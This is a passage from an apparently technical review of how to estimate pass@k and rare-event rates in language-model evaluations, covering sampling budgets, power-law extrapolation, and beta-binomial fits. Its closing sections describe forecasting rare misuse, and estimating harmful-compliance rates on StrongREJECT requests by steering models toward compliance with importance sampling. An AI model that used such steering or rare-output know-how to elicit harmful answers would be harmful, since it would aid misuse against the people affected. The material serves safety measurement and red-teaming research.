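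Kazdan and colleagues go further in directing samples to hard problems. At each step, their algorithm chooses the problem with the fewest passes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts and then at random. Easy problems therefore use very little of the budget, whereas the stopping rule gives each of them 16,384 samples. However, problems the model can never solve always have the fewest passes. Once every other problem has a pass, the algorithm uses the rest of the budget on these unsolvable problems, so a cap on attempts is still useful.

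### How many samples the study drew, and what they cost

Schaeffer and colleagues report about 500 million samples for GSM8K and 400 million for MATH, which doesn't fit the stopping rule. Their cost estimate assumes eight checkpoints for each model size, and the timing table lists nine sizes, for a total of 72 checkpoints. With 128 problems and at most 32,768 samples per problem at each checkpoint, the rule allows no more than 302 million samples per benchmark. Either the study used more checkpoints than the cost estimate assumes, or some problems got more samples than the rule allows. For GSM8K, samples drawn under the earlier rule could explain the excess.

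The published cost for GSM8K is more than 81,000 A100-hours, or $112,000. This is ten times too high for the sample count the paper gives. The text uses a minimum of 32,000 samples per problem, but the sum uses 320,000. The times in the table add up to 114 seconds for 128 samples at every size, so the sum is

8 checkpoints × 128 problems × 320,000 samples × 114/128 seconds ≈ 292 million seconds,

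which is 81,000 hours. At $1.39 an hour, the lowest of the four rental prices in the paper, that comes to about $112,000. With 32,000 samples, the same sum gives about 8,100 hours and $11,000.

The reported sample total supports the smaller number, because drawing 320,000 samples for every problem and checkpoint would have produced 2.9 billion samples, nearly six times that total. The cost estimate also still uses the old minimum of 32,000 samples, although the stopping rule in the same version starts at 16,384. Using 16,384 would lower the minimum time to about 4,200 hours and the minimum cost to about $5,800.

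These are lower bounds. A better estimate starts from the number of samples actually drawn. If the 500 million GSM8K samples were spread evenly over the nine model sizes, they took about 13,700 hours and cost $19,000. Each MATH sample takes slightly longer, so the 400 million MATH samples took about 11,800 hours and cost $16,000 if spread the same way. Both estimates would be lower if the small models produced more than an even share of the samples. Neither Schaeffer and colleagues' ICLR 2026 abstract nor their January 2026 online summary gives a corrected cost.

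### How the number of attempts changes the forecast

The curve that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to these samples is

−ln(pass@k) = E(k) + C₀(k) · C^(−α(k)).

It resembles OpenAI's curve for GPT-4, with an added constant, E. The second term shrinks as training compute grows, so pass@k levels off at exp(−E), or approaches 100% if E is zero. The brackets indicate that all three constants depend on k. As k increases, E falls to zero and the exponent α rises from about 0.12 to about 0.38. Halving the second term takes about 320 times as much training compute when α is 0.12, but only about six times as much when α is 0.38.

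Part of this change follows from the definition of pass@k. If more training doubles a problem's pass rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls from 6.9 to 6.2, a drop of 10%. With 1,000 attempts, the same improvement raises the chance of at least one pass from 63% to 86%, and the negative logarithm of that chance falls by 68%. The steeper exponent therefore doesn't mean the underlying pass rates improve faster.

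*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a matching pattern on HumanEval. For a fixed amount of training compute, −ln(pass@k) fell roughly as a power of k, and it fell more steeply for models with more compute. The paper describes this with the formula

ln(−ln pass@k) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C · ln k,

where A, α, β and δ are constants across all models and values of k. The last term links the two effects. If δ is negative, extra attempts help more at high compute, and extra compute helps more at high k.

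Schaeffer and colleagues tested how far ahead their compute curve could forecast. They fitted it only to checkpoints below a compute limit, predicted Pythia-12B's result, then raised the limit and repeated the test. The fitted constants stabilized only when the data included checkpoints within about 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target, or between 1/30 and 1/300 of its compute. A curve based on parameters and tokens separately had about the same range. A third curve, based on the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution, stabilized with models that used about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. All three curves predicted the final model about equally well, but the compute curve was slightly worse at small k.

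These results suggest a limit to what a larger sample budget can achieve. Even with at least 16,384 samples per problem for the checkpoints, the compute curve had to be fitted to models fairly close to the target. Some zero counts must have remained, but coarse resolution is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

Another obstacle is that models with the same C can differ in ability. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that their compute curve describes models that divide C optimally between parameters and training tokens. Any other division multiplies the second term by a penalty. If parameters and tokens have equal exponents in the scaling law that treats them separately, a model with ten times the optimal number of parameters for its compute performs like an optimally divided model with 30% of that compute when α is 0.12, and 6% when α is 0.38. Pythia's checkpoints don't follow the optimal division,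 because every size trains on the same 300 billion tokens, and early checkpoints of large models have seen very little text for their size.

The fitted exponent also gives a rough check on the compute rule, which keeps the expected number of passes constant if pass rates rise in proportion to C. With α at 0.12 and E at zero, the curve for single attempts rises faster than C while the average pass rate is below about 1 in 4,000, and more slowly above that. So the rule gives the weakest models too few samples to match the expected passes of stronger models, and its cap of a million samples makes the shortfall larger. If E is above zero, the crossover comes at a lower pass rate.

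### Making the problems easier instead

A forecaster can also raise the pass rates of small models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models varying amounts of information that a test normally withholds, which turns one benchmark into a range of easier ones on which even small models score above zero. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the method forecast the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points of the true value, 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

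That forecast covers a factor of 1,000 in compute, well beyond the range in which the compute curve for Pythia settled. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. Hints also widened the gaps between models, so comparisons needed fewer samples. One hinted sample per problem ranked nearly equal models as accurately as five ordinary ones. But hinted scores are less direct evidence about the original task. The forecast depends on a stable relationship between performance with and without hints, and hints only approximately preserve the order of the models.

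*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) keeps the problems unchanged but shares information between them. It uses a model from educational testing in which a pass rate depends on the language model's ability, the problem's difficulty, and how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. A problem with no observed passes then gets a small positive estimated pass rate based on results from other problems. That estimate is only as accurate as the assumed curve relating ability to pass rate, which is hard to check against data at pass rates too low to observe.

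### What a fixed share of training compute buys

The compute rule suits a researcher who wants to compare many small models. A developer with one large model might instead reserve a fixed share, f, of its training compute for evaluation. An idealised calculation shows how many samples that share would buy. Testing m problems with n samples each, at T tokens per sample, takes 2NT · mn operations. Setting this equal to f · 6ND and solving for n gives

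n = 3fD / (mT).

Suppose f is 1%, the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the benchmark has 1,000 problems. *CoScale-RL* (2026) gives a length of about 10,000 tokens for solutions to its combinatorics and probability problems. If T is 10,000, then n is 45,000 samples per problem, which gives the developer a 95% chance of detecting a pass rate of 1 in 15,000.

The formula depends on the number of training tokens but not on the size of the model, because a model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much compute both to train on the same text and to sample. Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on one, so 1% of the training compute is enough to generate 3% as many tokens as the model trained on, or 450 billion in this example.

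Developers usually train larger models on more text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) restates the standard result that the best numbers of parameters and training tokens each grow roughly as √C. If a developer follows that rule and T stays fixed, n also grows as √C, so a hundred times as much training compute allows ten times as many samples per problem. The table assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, a 1% share and 1,000 problems.

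| Training compute | Training tokens | Samples per problem at 10,000 tokens each | Samples per problem at 1 million tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.18 trillion | 550 | 5 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.8 trillion | 5,500 | 55 |
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 55,000 | 550 |

The gain disappears if sample length T grows as √C, and n falls if T grows faster. For example, a model trained with 10²² operations that answers in 10,000 tokens gets 550 samples per problem. A model with 10,000 times as much training compute that works as an agent for a million tokens per run also gets 550.

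Long runs take more compute than this table implies, because 2N operations per token leaves out attention. *AgentTTS* (2025) puts the full amount per token at about 2N + 4Lwt for a model with L layers of width w and t tokens already in the text. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, attention doubles the total compute of a run of about 107,000 tokens. A run of a million tokens takes about ten times as much as the simple formula gives. Restricting attention to part of the text, or having the agent discard old text, would reduce this.

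Developers can also depart from the square-root rule. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* chooses model size, training tokens and the number of samples together, and finds that counting the compute for sampling favours smaller models trained on more text. Training this way also increases n. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets about three times as many samples per problem as a model trained with the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter.

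The calculation also treats training as one pass over text, which leaves out reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into three parts: generating answers, scoring them with a reference model, and updating the model being trained. By the usual approximations, these take 2N, 2N and 6N operations per token. If f is a share of pretraining and reinforcement learning compute combined, and reinforcement learning uses R tokens, the formula becomes n = f(3D + 5R)/(mT). In the example with 15 trillion training tokens, R would have to reach 9 trillion to double n.

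Unusual architectures require changes to the 6ND estimate of training compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only part of the network, N means the active parameters. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which one module runs once per chunk of text instead of once per token, which makes 6ND inaccurate. The cancellation still holds in both cases as long as training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one.

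Setting the sample budget as a share of training compute is less reliable when the share is measured in money or hours. Training processes many tokens in parallel, while generation produces each answer one token at a time and often uses the chip less efficiently, so 1% of the operations can take more than 1% of the GPU time. The formula also leaves out the prompt and any tool output that the model reads. Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the prompt processing by generating 128 answers to a problem at once, which let the software process the shared prompt only once. The formula also excludes the cost of running tests, hosting the environments that agents work in, and paying people to check passes. An outside evaluator has no training budget to take a share of and pays market prices for each token.

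The developer can draw 45,000 samples per problem only by using the whole 1% on one test of one model. If the same share has to cover testing ten checkpoints on five benchmarks of 1,000 problems each, it allows 900 samples per problem, and the smallest pass rate that the developer has a 95% chance of detecting rises from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 300.

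## Predicting many-attempt results from few samples

An evaluator who can draw only 78 samples per problem but wants to know pass@10,000 has to extrapolate, which requires an assumption about pass rates too small to measure with 78 samples. Researchers test such assumptions by drawing a very large number of samples, hiding most of them, and checking whether an estimator given only the rest can predict the full set's result.

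### Hiding most of the samples

Kazdan and colleagues took their data from Large Language Monkeys, which has 10,000 samples per problem for 128 problems from MATH and 128 from CodeContests. They shuffled each problem's results and fitted the estimators to at most 10,000 of a model's 1.28 million samples on a benchmark, or about 78 per problem if split evenly. They used the estimators to predict pass@k for values of k from 100 to 10,000 and compared the predictions with pass@k computed from all the samples.

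This design takes almost no additional compute once the samples exist, and anyone can repeat it with other budgets and estimators. However, the reference value is also an estimate, and it gets noisier as k approaches 10,000, where it is either 0 or 1 for each problem. If 20 of the 128 problems had pass rates of 1 in 10,000, those problems alone would give the reference pass@10,000 a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

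### Why the average follows a power law

Many extrapolations rely on Brown and colleagues' finding that, in these data, −ln(pass@k) for a whole benchmark often falls roughly as a power of k. This is odd because a power law falls far more slowly than the chance of failing a single problem k times in a row, (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. At a pass rate p of 10%, that chance is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100.

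Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the pattern to differences between problems. Let f(p) be the density of pass rates across the benchmark, so that f(p)dp is the share of problems with rates between p and p + dp. The average chance of failing k times is

1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is tiny unless p is around 1/k or smaller. Only the shape of f near zero matters, therefore. Suppose that f(p) is close to Cp^(b−1) there, with C and b positive. Substituting u = kp gives

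∫ Cp^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = Ck^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = CΓ(b) · k^(−b).

As k grows, the upper limit of the integral over u grows too, and the integral, which starts at zero, approaches a constant, the gamma function Γ(b). The sum of the exponentials therefore approaches a power law in k. When pass@k is close to 1, −ln(pass@k) is almost equal to 1 − pass@k, so it follows the same law.

The result can also be understood without calculus. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with pass rates well above 1/k and failed those with rates well below it. The share of problems with rates below 1/k is Ck^(−b)/b, which shrinks as a power of k. A problem with pass rate p gets solved quickly once k passes 1/p, but some problems always have smaller rates. For example, if pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1).

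Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. If −ln(pass@k) follows a power law with exponent b at large k, the density of pass rates must behave like p^(b−1) near zero, provided the density is reasonably smooth and no share of the problems has a pass rate of exactly zero. If some problems are impossible, pass@k levels off below 100% instead. If every pass rate is above some positive minimum, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially. This happens on any finite benchmark that a model can fully solve, because the hardest problem eventually accounts for almost all of the unsolved share.

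For Pythia models on MATH, the fitted exponents rise from 0.19 at 70 million parameters to 0.37 at 12 billion. At these exponents, ten times as many attempts reduce −ln(pass@k) by 36% for the smallest model and 57% for the largest.

The theorems describe pass@k as it approaches 100%, and some of these models were far from that level. As Pythia-160M's pass@k rose from 0.27% to 57%, −ln(pass@k) fell from 5.9 to 0.56, while the unsolved share fell only from 99.7% to 43%, so the two quantities were not interchangeable. The fitted power law predicts a 0.14% success rate for this model at one attempt, about half the measured rate. Better evidence for the explanation comes from fitting a distribution to the models' pass rates and calculating the pass@k curve it implies. The exponents of these implied curves agreed closely with those fitted directly to the models' pass@k curves.

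It is less clear why benchmarks should have so many very hard problems. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that show a neat power law. In either case, the pattern would depend on the benchmarks as much as on the models, and a new benchmark might not show it. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives the same kind of law for an exactly solvable linear model. Once that model has learned enough for its bias to be negligible, the exponent depends only on how common the hardest cases are. But in this setup the model's prediction stays fixed and the target varies between attempts, so the result supports the mathematics more than any claim about language models.

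### Log-log regression

The simplest way to extrapolate is to estimate pass@k for every k up to n, plot the results on logarithmic axes, and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues list several faults in this method.

The points depend on each other, which Yang also had to allow for. On a single problem, they are all calculated from the same count of passes. They also have different variances, while ordinary regression treats them as equally reliable. For a problem with a pass rate of 1% and 100 samples, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point for the estimate of pass@1 and 48 percentage points for the estimate of pass@100. Taking logarithms changes these standard deviations but doesn't make them equal.

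The more serious problem is that the curve may not yet be straight in the range the evaluator can measure. Suppose 90% of problems have pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the other 10% have rates concentrated near zero, with b = 0.1. The unsolved share falls from 54% after one attempt to 16% after ten, mostly because the model solves more of the ordinary problems. A straight line through those two points predicts that 0.38% will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 3.8%, ten times higher, because almost all the problems still unsolved by then are hard ones.

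Kazdan and colleagues also found that the regression often predicted pass rates above 100%, which they capped at 100% before scoring. This happens because the version they describe fits a straight line to ln(pass@k) against ln(k). If pass@10 is 20% and pass@100 is 40%, that line gives 80% at 1,000 attempts and 160% at 10,000. The power law in Large Language Monkeys instead fits a straight line to ln(−ln(pass@k)) against ln(k), which keeps predictions below 100% and gives 74% at 10,000 attempts from the same two points. The comparison therefore uses a weaker form of regression than the one that made the power law well known, although the other faults apply to both.

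### Fitting the distribution of pass rates

If the hardest problems determine pass@k at large k, an evaluator can estimate the distribution of pass rates and calculate the curve from it. However, problems with pass rates between 0 and about 1/n mostly show no successes in n samples, so the samples can't distinguish their rates. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that the evaluator still knows how many problems had no successes. They chose a family of distributions and divided the range of pass rates into bins, with all the problems that had no successes in the lowest bin. They then adjusted the distribution's parameters until the expected number of problems in each bin matched the data as well as possible.

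They used a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Its density near zero is approximately proportional to p^(α−1), so α is the exponent of the power law. They added a third parameter for the maximum pass rate because a weak model's best rate on a hard benchmark may be only 1% or 10%.

In tests on simulated data with a known exponent of 0.15, this discretised fit had about a tenth of the relative error of least-squares regression, which needed 100 to 10,000 times as much sampling to reach the same accuracy. The simulated pass rates came from beta distributions, which favoured the method. The fit also worked with the similar Kumaraswamy distribution, but that has the same power-law shape near zero, so the result is only weak evidence of how the fit performs when the assumed shape is wrong.

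Kazdan and colleagues, including Schaeffer, later found that the discretised fit puts too much weight on small pass rates. They simulated 10,000 problems with evenly spread pass rates, drew 100 samples for each, and got a fitted curve visibly skewed towards zero. On real data, the method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. The earlier paper had used the fit to estimate the exponent and had not tried to predict pass@k beyond the available samples.

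Their replacement skips the bins and works directly with the counts. If a problem's pass rate is p, the number of passes c in n samples follows a binomial distribution. Averaging that over a beta distribution of pass rates gives the *beta-binomial* probability

P(c) = C(n, c) · B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β),

where B(x, y) is the beta function, the integral of p^(x−1)(1 − p)^(y−1) from 0 to 1. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the problems and finds the α and β that make the product largest. The forecast is then

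pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

A problem with no passes in n attempts contributes B(α, n + β)/B(α, β), the chance that a problem drawn from the distribution would fail n times, so zero counts need no special treatment. The formula also allows for noise in the other counts, so a problem with one pass in 100 need not have a rate near 1%. The number of attempts can also differ between problems. Binning observed rates handles this poorly because it puts 1 pass in 10 and 100 in 1,000 in the same bin.

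The earlier paper called the maximum-rate parameter critical for a good fit. Kazdan and colleagues derived a likelihood that includes the parameter, but left it out after finding that it did not improve predictions.

### Giving hard problems more attempts

Because easy problems hardly affect pass@k at large k, Kazdan and colleagues use most of the budget on hard ones. They always sample the problem with the fewest passes, breaking ties by the fewest attempts. No problem has any passes at the start, so each gets one attempt. Once a problem passes, it is not sampled again until all the others have passed too. This is in effect Haldane's inverse sampling, with the required number of passes starting at 1 and one budget shared by the whole benchmark.

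Suppose 100 of 128 problems have pass rates of 10% and the other 28 are very hard. Getting one pass on each of the 100 takes about 1,000 attempts in total. In a 10,000-sample budget, that leaves about 320 attempts for each hard problem, four times as many as an even split would. Stopping at the first pass makes the simple estimate c/n too high on average, but it doesn't distort the beta-binomial fit. The stopping rule depends only on results the evaluator has already seen, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve α or β.

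To justify the rule, Kazdan and colleagues worked out the best allocation for an evaluator who already knows every pass rate. They considered the plug-in estimator, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. With many samples, its variance on one problem is approximately

k² · p(1 − p)^(2k−1) / n.

For a fixed total budget, the sum of such terms is smallest when each problem's n is proportional to the square root of its numerator. The factor k² is the same for every problem, which leaves

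n ∝ √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)).

At k = 1 this is the Neyman allocation, which gives the most samples to problems with a pass rate of 0.5. As k grows, the peak moves to a pass rate of 1/(2k). For pass@1,000, a problem with a pass rate of 0.05% should get about 3,000 times as many samples as one with a pass rate of 1%, because the model is almost certain to solve the easier problem within 1,000 attempts.

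The formula gives the very hardest problems fewer samples than somewhat easier ones. A problem with a pass rate of 0.001% gets only 23% as many samples as one at the peak, and an impossible problem gets none. The practical rule instead gives more samples to problems at this extreme, because an evaluator can't recognise an impossible problem in advance. The derivation assumes enough samples for the number of passes to be roughly normally distributed, which fails when most counts are zero. It also applies to the plug-in estimator, and Kazdan and colleagues only conjecture that similar allocations help the beta-binomial fit.

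In their simulations, the rule helped most when one problem had a pass rate of 0.01% and all the others had rates between 10% and 30%. It made little difference when most problems were hard, because few samples were left over from easy ones. They could not isolate its benefit on the real datasets.

### Accuracy on MATH and CodeContests

Kazdan and colleagues tested three to six models on each of two benchmarks, MATH and CodeContests. Their full method, with adaptive sampling and the beta-binomial fit, had the lowest mean squared error against the reference values at almost every combination of budget and k. For some models, its error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The regression did worst, and its predictions diverged from the reference values soon after k exceeded the number of samples per problem.

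These results are good evidence that an evaluator can usefully estimate pass@k for k up to 10,000 with under 1% of the samples on benchmarks like these. They are weaker evidence about the extreme tail, partly because the researchers measured squared error. Predicting 99.9% when the truth is 99% adds less than 0.0001 to the squared error, even though the predicted unsolved share is a tenth of the true share.

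The tests also can't detect a fault shared by the visible and hidden samples, which come from the same problems and are scored by the same grader. If many of Pythia's passes on MATH are guesses, an estimator can predict pass@10,000 accurately and still be a poor measure of how many problems the model can actually solve.

### Estimators that allow a pass rate of zero

A beta distribution always predicts that pass@k will eventually reach 100%, because it can't assign a pass rate of exactly zero to any share of the problems. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark on which half of the problems have a pass rate of 30% and the other half are impossible, so the true pass@k levels off at 50%. When a small sampling budget was split evenly across the problems, the fit couldn't distinguish impossible problems from hard ones, and its forecast of pass@1,000 was too high. Adaptive sampling brought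 the forecast down to the true value much faster by drawing more failures on the impossible problems.

An evaluator can also learn a distribution of pass rates from all the problems and then use it as the prior for each one. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (ICML 2026), tested estimators of this kind. If the learned prior is a beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 3, a problem with no passes in 100 samples has an estimated pass rate of 0.3/103.3, or 0.29%. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely would give 0.98%, and the raw count gives zero. The benchmark's estimated pass@k is the average of the pass@k estimates for its problems.

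Some of Verine and colleagues' priors are *zero-inflated*, meaning they reserve a share of the problems for a pass rate of exactly zero. If 20% of problems have no successes in the sample and the beta part of the prior accounts for half of those, each problem without a success has a 50% chance of being impossible. Across CodeContests and two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, they found zero inflation especially informative where many pass rates were at or near zero. They also propose ΔPass, which measures how much additional samples are likely to help, and note that its meaning depends on the fitted prior.

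The same approach can produce error bars. Bowyer and colleagues point out that an interval for pass@k on one problem follows easily from a Bayesian interval for that problem's pass rate, but an interval for a whole benchmark needs a model of how pass rates vary across problems. They could not see how to build an equivalent interval from the central limit theorem.

### What twenty zero counts leave open

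Suppose a model attempts each of 100 problems 100 times, solving 80 of them at least once and failing the other 20 every time. If it would solve all 80 given 100,000 attempts at each, the forecast for pass@100,000 depends entirely on the other 20. The table shows the probability of seeing no successes on those 20 problems if they all have the same pass rate, first with 100 samples per problem and then with 10,000.

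| Pass rate on the 20 problems | Chance of no passes in 100 samples each | Chance of no passes in 10,000 samples each | pass@100,000 for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.82 | 81.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 92.6% |
| 0.0001 | 0.82 | 0.000000002 | almost 100% |

Suppose 20 of 100 problems have no successes in 100 samples each. Success rates of 0 and 0.0001 on those 20 problems fit the data almost equally well, with likelihoods of 1 and 0.82. But pass@100,000 can be at most 80% if the rate is 0, and is close to 100% if the rate is 0.0001. If ten of the 20 problems are impossible and the other ten have a rate of 0.001, the likelihood is 0.37 and pass@100,000 is 90%.

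A beta-binomial fit would still return a single number. If its exponent α were 0.2, the unsolved share would fall from 20% at 100 attempts to about 5% at 100,000. If α were 0.4, it would fall to about 1.3%. The counts on the 80 easier problems help determine α, so the forecast for the hard problems partly reflects how the easier ones differ from each other. That is reasonable if one smooth curve describes both groups, but we can't tell from the 20 zero counts whether one does.

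*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that, however many problems are tested, the success counts from n samples per problem determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, where p is a problem's pass rate. Pass@k for k above n depends on higher powers. For instance, with one sample per problem, an evaluator can learn that the average pass rate is 50%. But pass@2 is 75% if every problem has a 50% pass rate, and 50% if half the problems are always solved and the rest never are, and the evaluator can't tell these cases apart. The paper treats the power-law tail and the beta distribution as useful modelling assumptions that the counts alone can't establish.

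More samples on the hard problems help. If all 20 have a pass rate of 0.0001, then drawing 1,500 samples on each gives a 95% chance of at least one pass among them. That takes 30,000 samples, three times the original budget.

Retrospective tests also cannot measure pass rates below some limit, though their limit is lower. With 10,000 samples per problem, the hidden data could rule out a rate of 0.0001 on all 20 problems, but could not distinguish 0.000001 from zero, and even 0.00001 would remain plausible. A rate of 0.0001 is harder to rule out on a single problem, because such a problem shows no passes in 10,000 samples 37% of the time. Success at predicting pass@10,000 from 78 samples per problem is therefore a reason to trust the method up to about 10,000 attempts. A forecast of pass@1,000,000 would depend on pass rates too low for the test to measure.

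### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale

Developers face a related problem when millions of people send a model different queries. They need to know how likely the worst query is to trigger an unwanted behaviour, rather than how often one query does so over many attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a much smaller set of queries. They measured each query's probability of producing the behaviour and extrapolated from the ten highest values. Their forecast therefore depends on the queries most likely to produce the behaviour, whereas pass@k at large k depends on the problems with the lowest pass rates.

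They assume that −ln(q) falls as a power of the number of queries, where q is the highest probability expected among them. This form follows, under fairly general conditions, from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Suppose q is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000. Then −ln(q) has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Under the assumption, it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so q would be 0.56% among 10,000 queries and 2.1% among 100,000.

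The retrospective design is the same as before, except that queries are hidden instead of samples. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

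Most of these experiments avoided the resolution limit by calculating the probability of one output directly from the model's token probabilities. This method takes little compute and can measure very small probabilities, but it misses other wordings of the same answer. A smaller experiment estimated the probabilities by drawing 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries, and many, but not all, of the highest values still followed the expected pattern. Sampling at that scale takes a lot of compute, which the researchers suggest reducing by stopping early on low-risk queries or using importance sampling.

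The forecasts also assume that users' queries resemble the test queries. That assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model's refusals or users find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. They had no reference data for a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones, because generating it would have cost too much.

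## Estimating pass rates too small for direct sampling

At a pass rate of one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing a pass, and about 100 million for a standard error of 10% of the pass rate. Physicists and chemists have the same problem when they simulate rare events, such as a protein folding. Their two standard methods are to sample from an altered system in which the event is common and then correct for the alteration, or to split the event into stages that are each fairly common. Researchers now use both methods on language models. Evaluators can also calculate the probability of a known solution from the model's token probabilities, without sampling.

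### Importance sampling

Suppose a model almost always refuses a dangerous request. It begins its answer with "Sure" once in 1,000 samples and then complies in 10% of those cases, so it complies with probability 0.0001. Importance sampling estimates this rate in four steps:

1. Choose a *proposal*, which is a second distribution of outputs in which the event is common. Here the proposal begins with "Sure" half the time and then continues exactly as the original model would.
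2. Draw samples from the proposal and grade them. About 5% comply.
3. Give each compliant sample a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Everything after "Sure" is equally likely under both, so the weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.
4. Add the weights and divide by the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, about 50 comply, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001.

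The estimate has a relative standard error of 14%. Direct sampling would need about 526,000 samples to match that, and 1,000 direct samples would contain no compliant answers 90% of the time.

The method can fail badly if the proposal rarely samples one of the ways the event can happen. Suppose the original model also begins with "Step 1" once in 1,000 samples and complies in 10% of those cases, which doubles the true rate to 0.0002, but the proposal begins with "Step 1" only once in 100,000 samples. A compliant answer that begins this way has a weight of 0.001/0.00001 = 100, but it appears in only about one evaluation in 1,000. In the others, the estimate is about 0.0001, half the true rate, and the apparent error is still only 14%, so nearly everyone who used the method would underestimate the rate without any warning. When such an answer does appear, it raises the estimate to about 0.1,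 which is 500 times the true rate. The estimator is still unbiased, because these rare overestimates offset the frequent underestimates on average.

The best possible proposal would draw only passing outputs, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every weight would then equal the pass rate, and one sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing the pass rate, so researchers approximate it.

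Long outputs make this harder, because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If each token of a 200-token answer is 5% more likely under the original model than under the proposal, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

### Rare inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was the first systematic study of this problem for language models. It estimated how often a random string of tokens would make a model produce a chosen token. Each model always gave its most likely next token, so only the input was random. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers, and the probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

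To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls. With that budget, direct sampling would miss a one-in-a-billion token more than 99.99% of the time. Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that gave the target token a high score, then reweighted them to correct for the biased sampling. Other methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations. One of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand activations give a million combinations, but the method assumes that the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and that both did better than direct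 sampling.

The same average failure rate can describe different risks. If one input in a million always triggers a failure, an attacker who finds that input succeeds every time, while someone who keeps repeating a different input never does. If every input triggers the failure with probability one in a million, anyone can cause it by trying often enough. An estimation method that works for one case may not work for the other.

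### Rare outputs from a steered model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model's randomly sampled answers to a fixed request are harmful. It covers five open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it gave 10,000 random answers to each.

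A judge model graded the answers, and its false alarms inflate that figure. At one false alarm per 10,000 answers, 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful answer even if the tested model always refused. When the judge graded answers from another model, Olmo-3-7B, it found no harmful answers to 82% of the requests, so its false alarm rate must be below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

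To make a proposal, the researchers used *activation steering*. They took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples and added a multiple of it to the activations during generation, which made compliance more common. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but the answers become less typical of the original model and the importance weights vary more. The researchers therefore mixed the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switched back to the original model after the first few tokens. Tokens generated after the switch don't change the weight.

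With 1,000 weighted samples per request, most estimates agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But at that rate, 10,000 direct samples contain one pass on average, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for one pass runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%. They also excluded requests with no passes in direct sampling, so the remaining direct counts for the rarest events were too high on average. The comparison is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for rates down to about 1 in 1,000, but weak evidence for lower rates.

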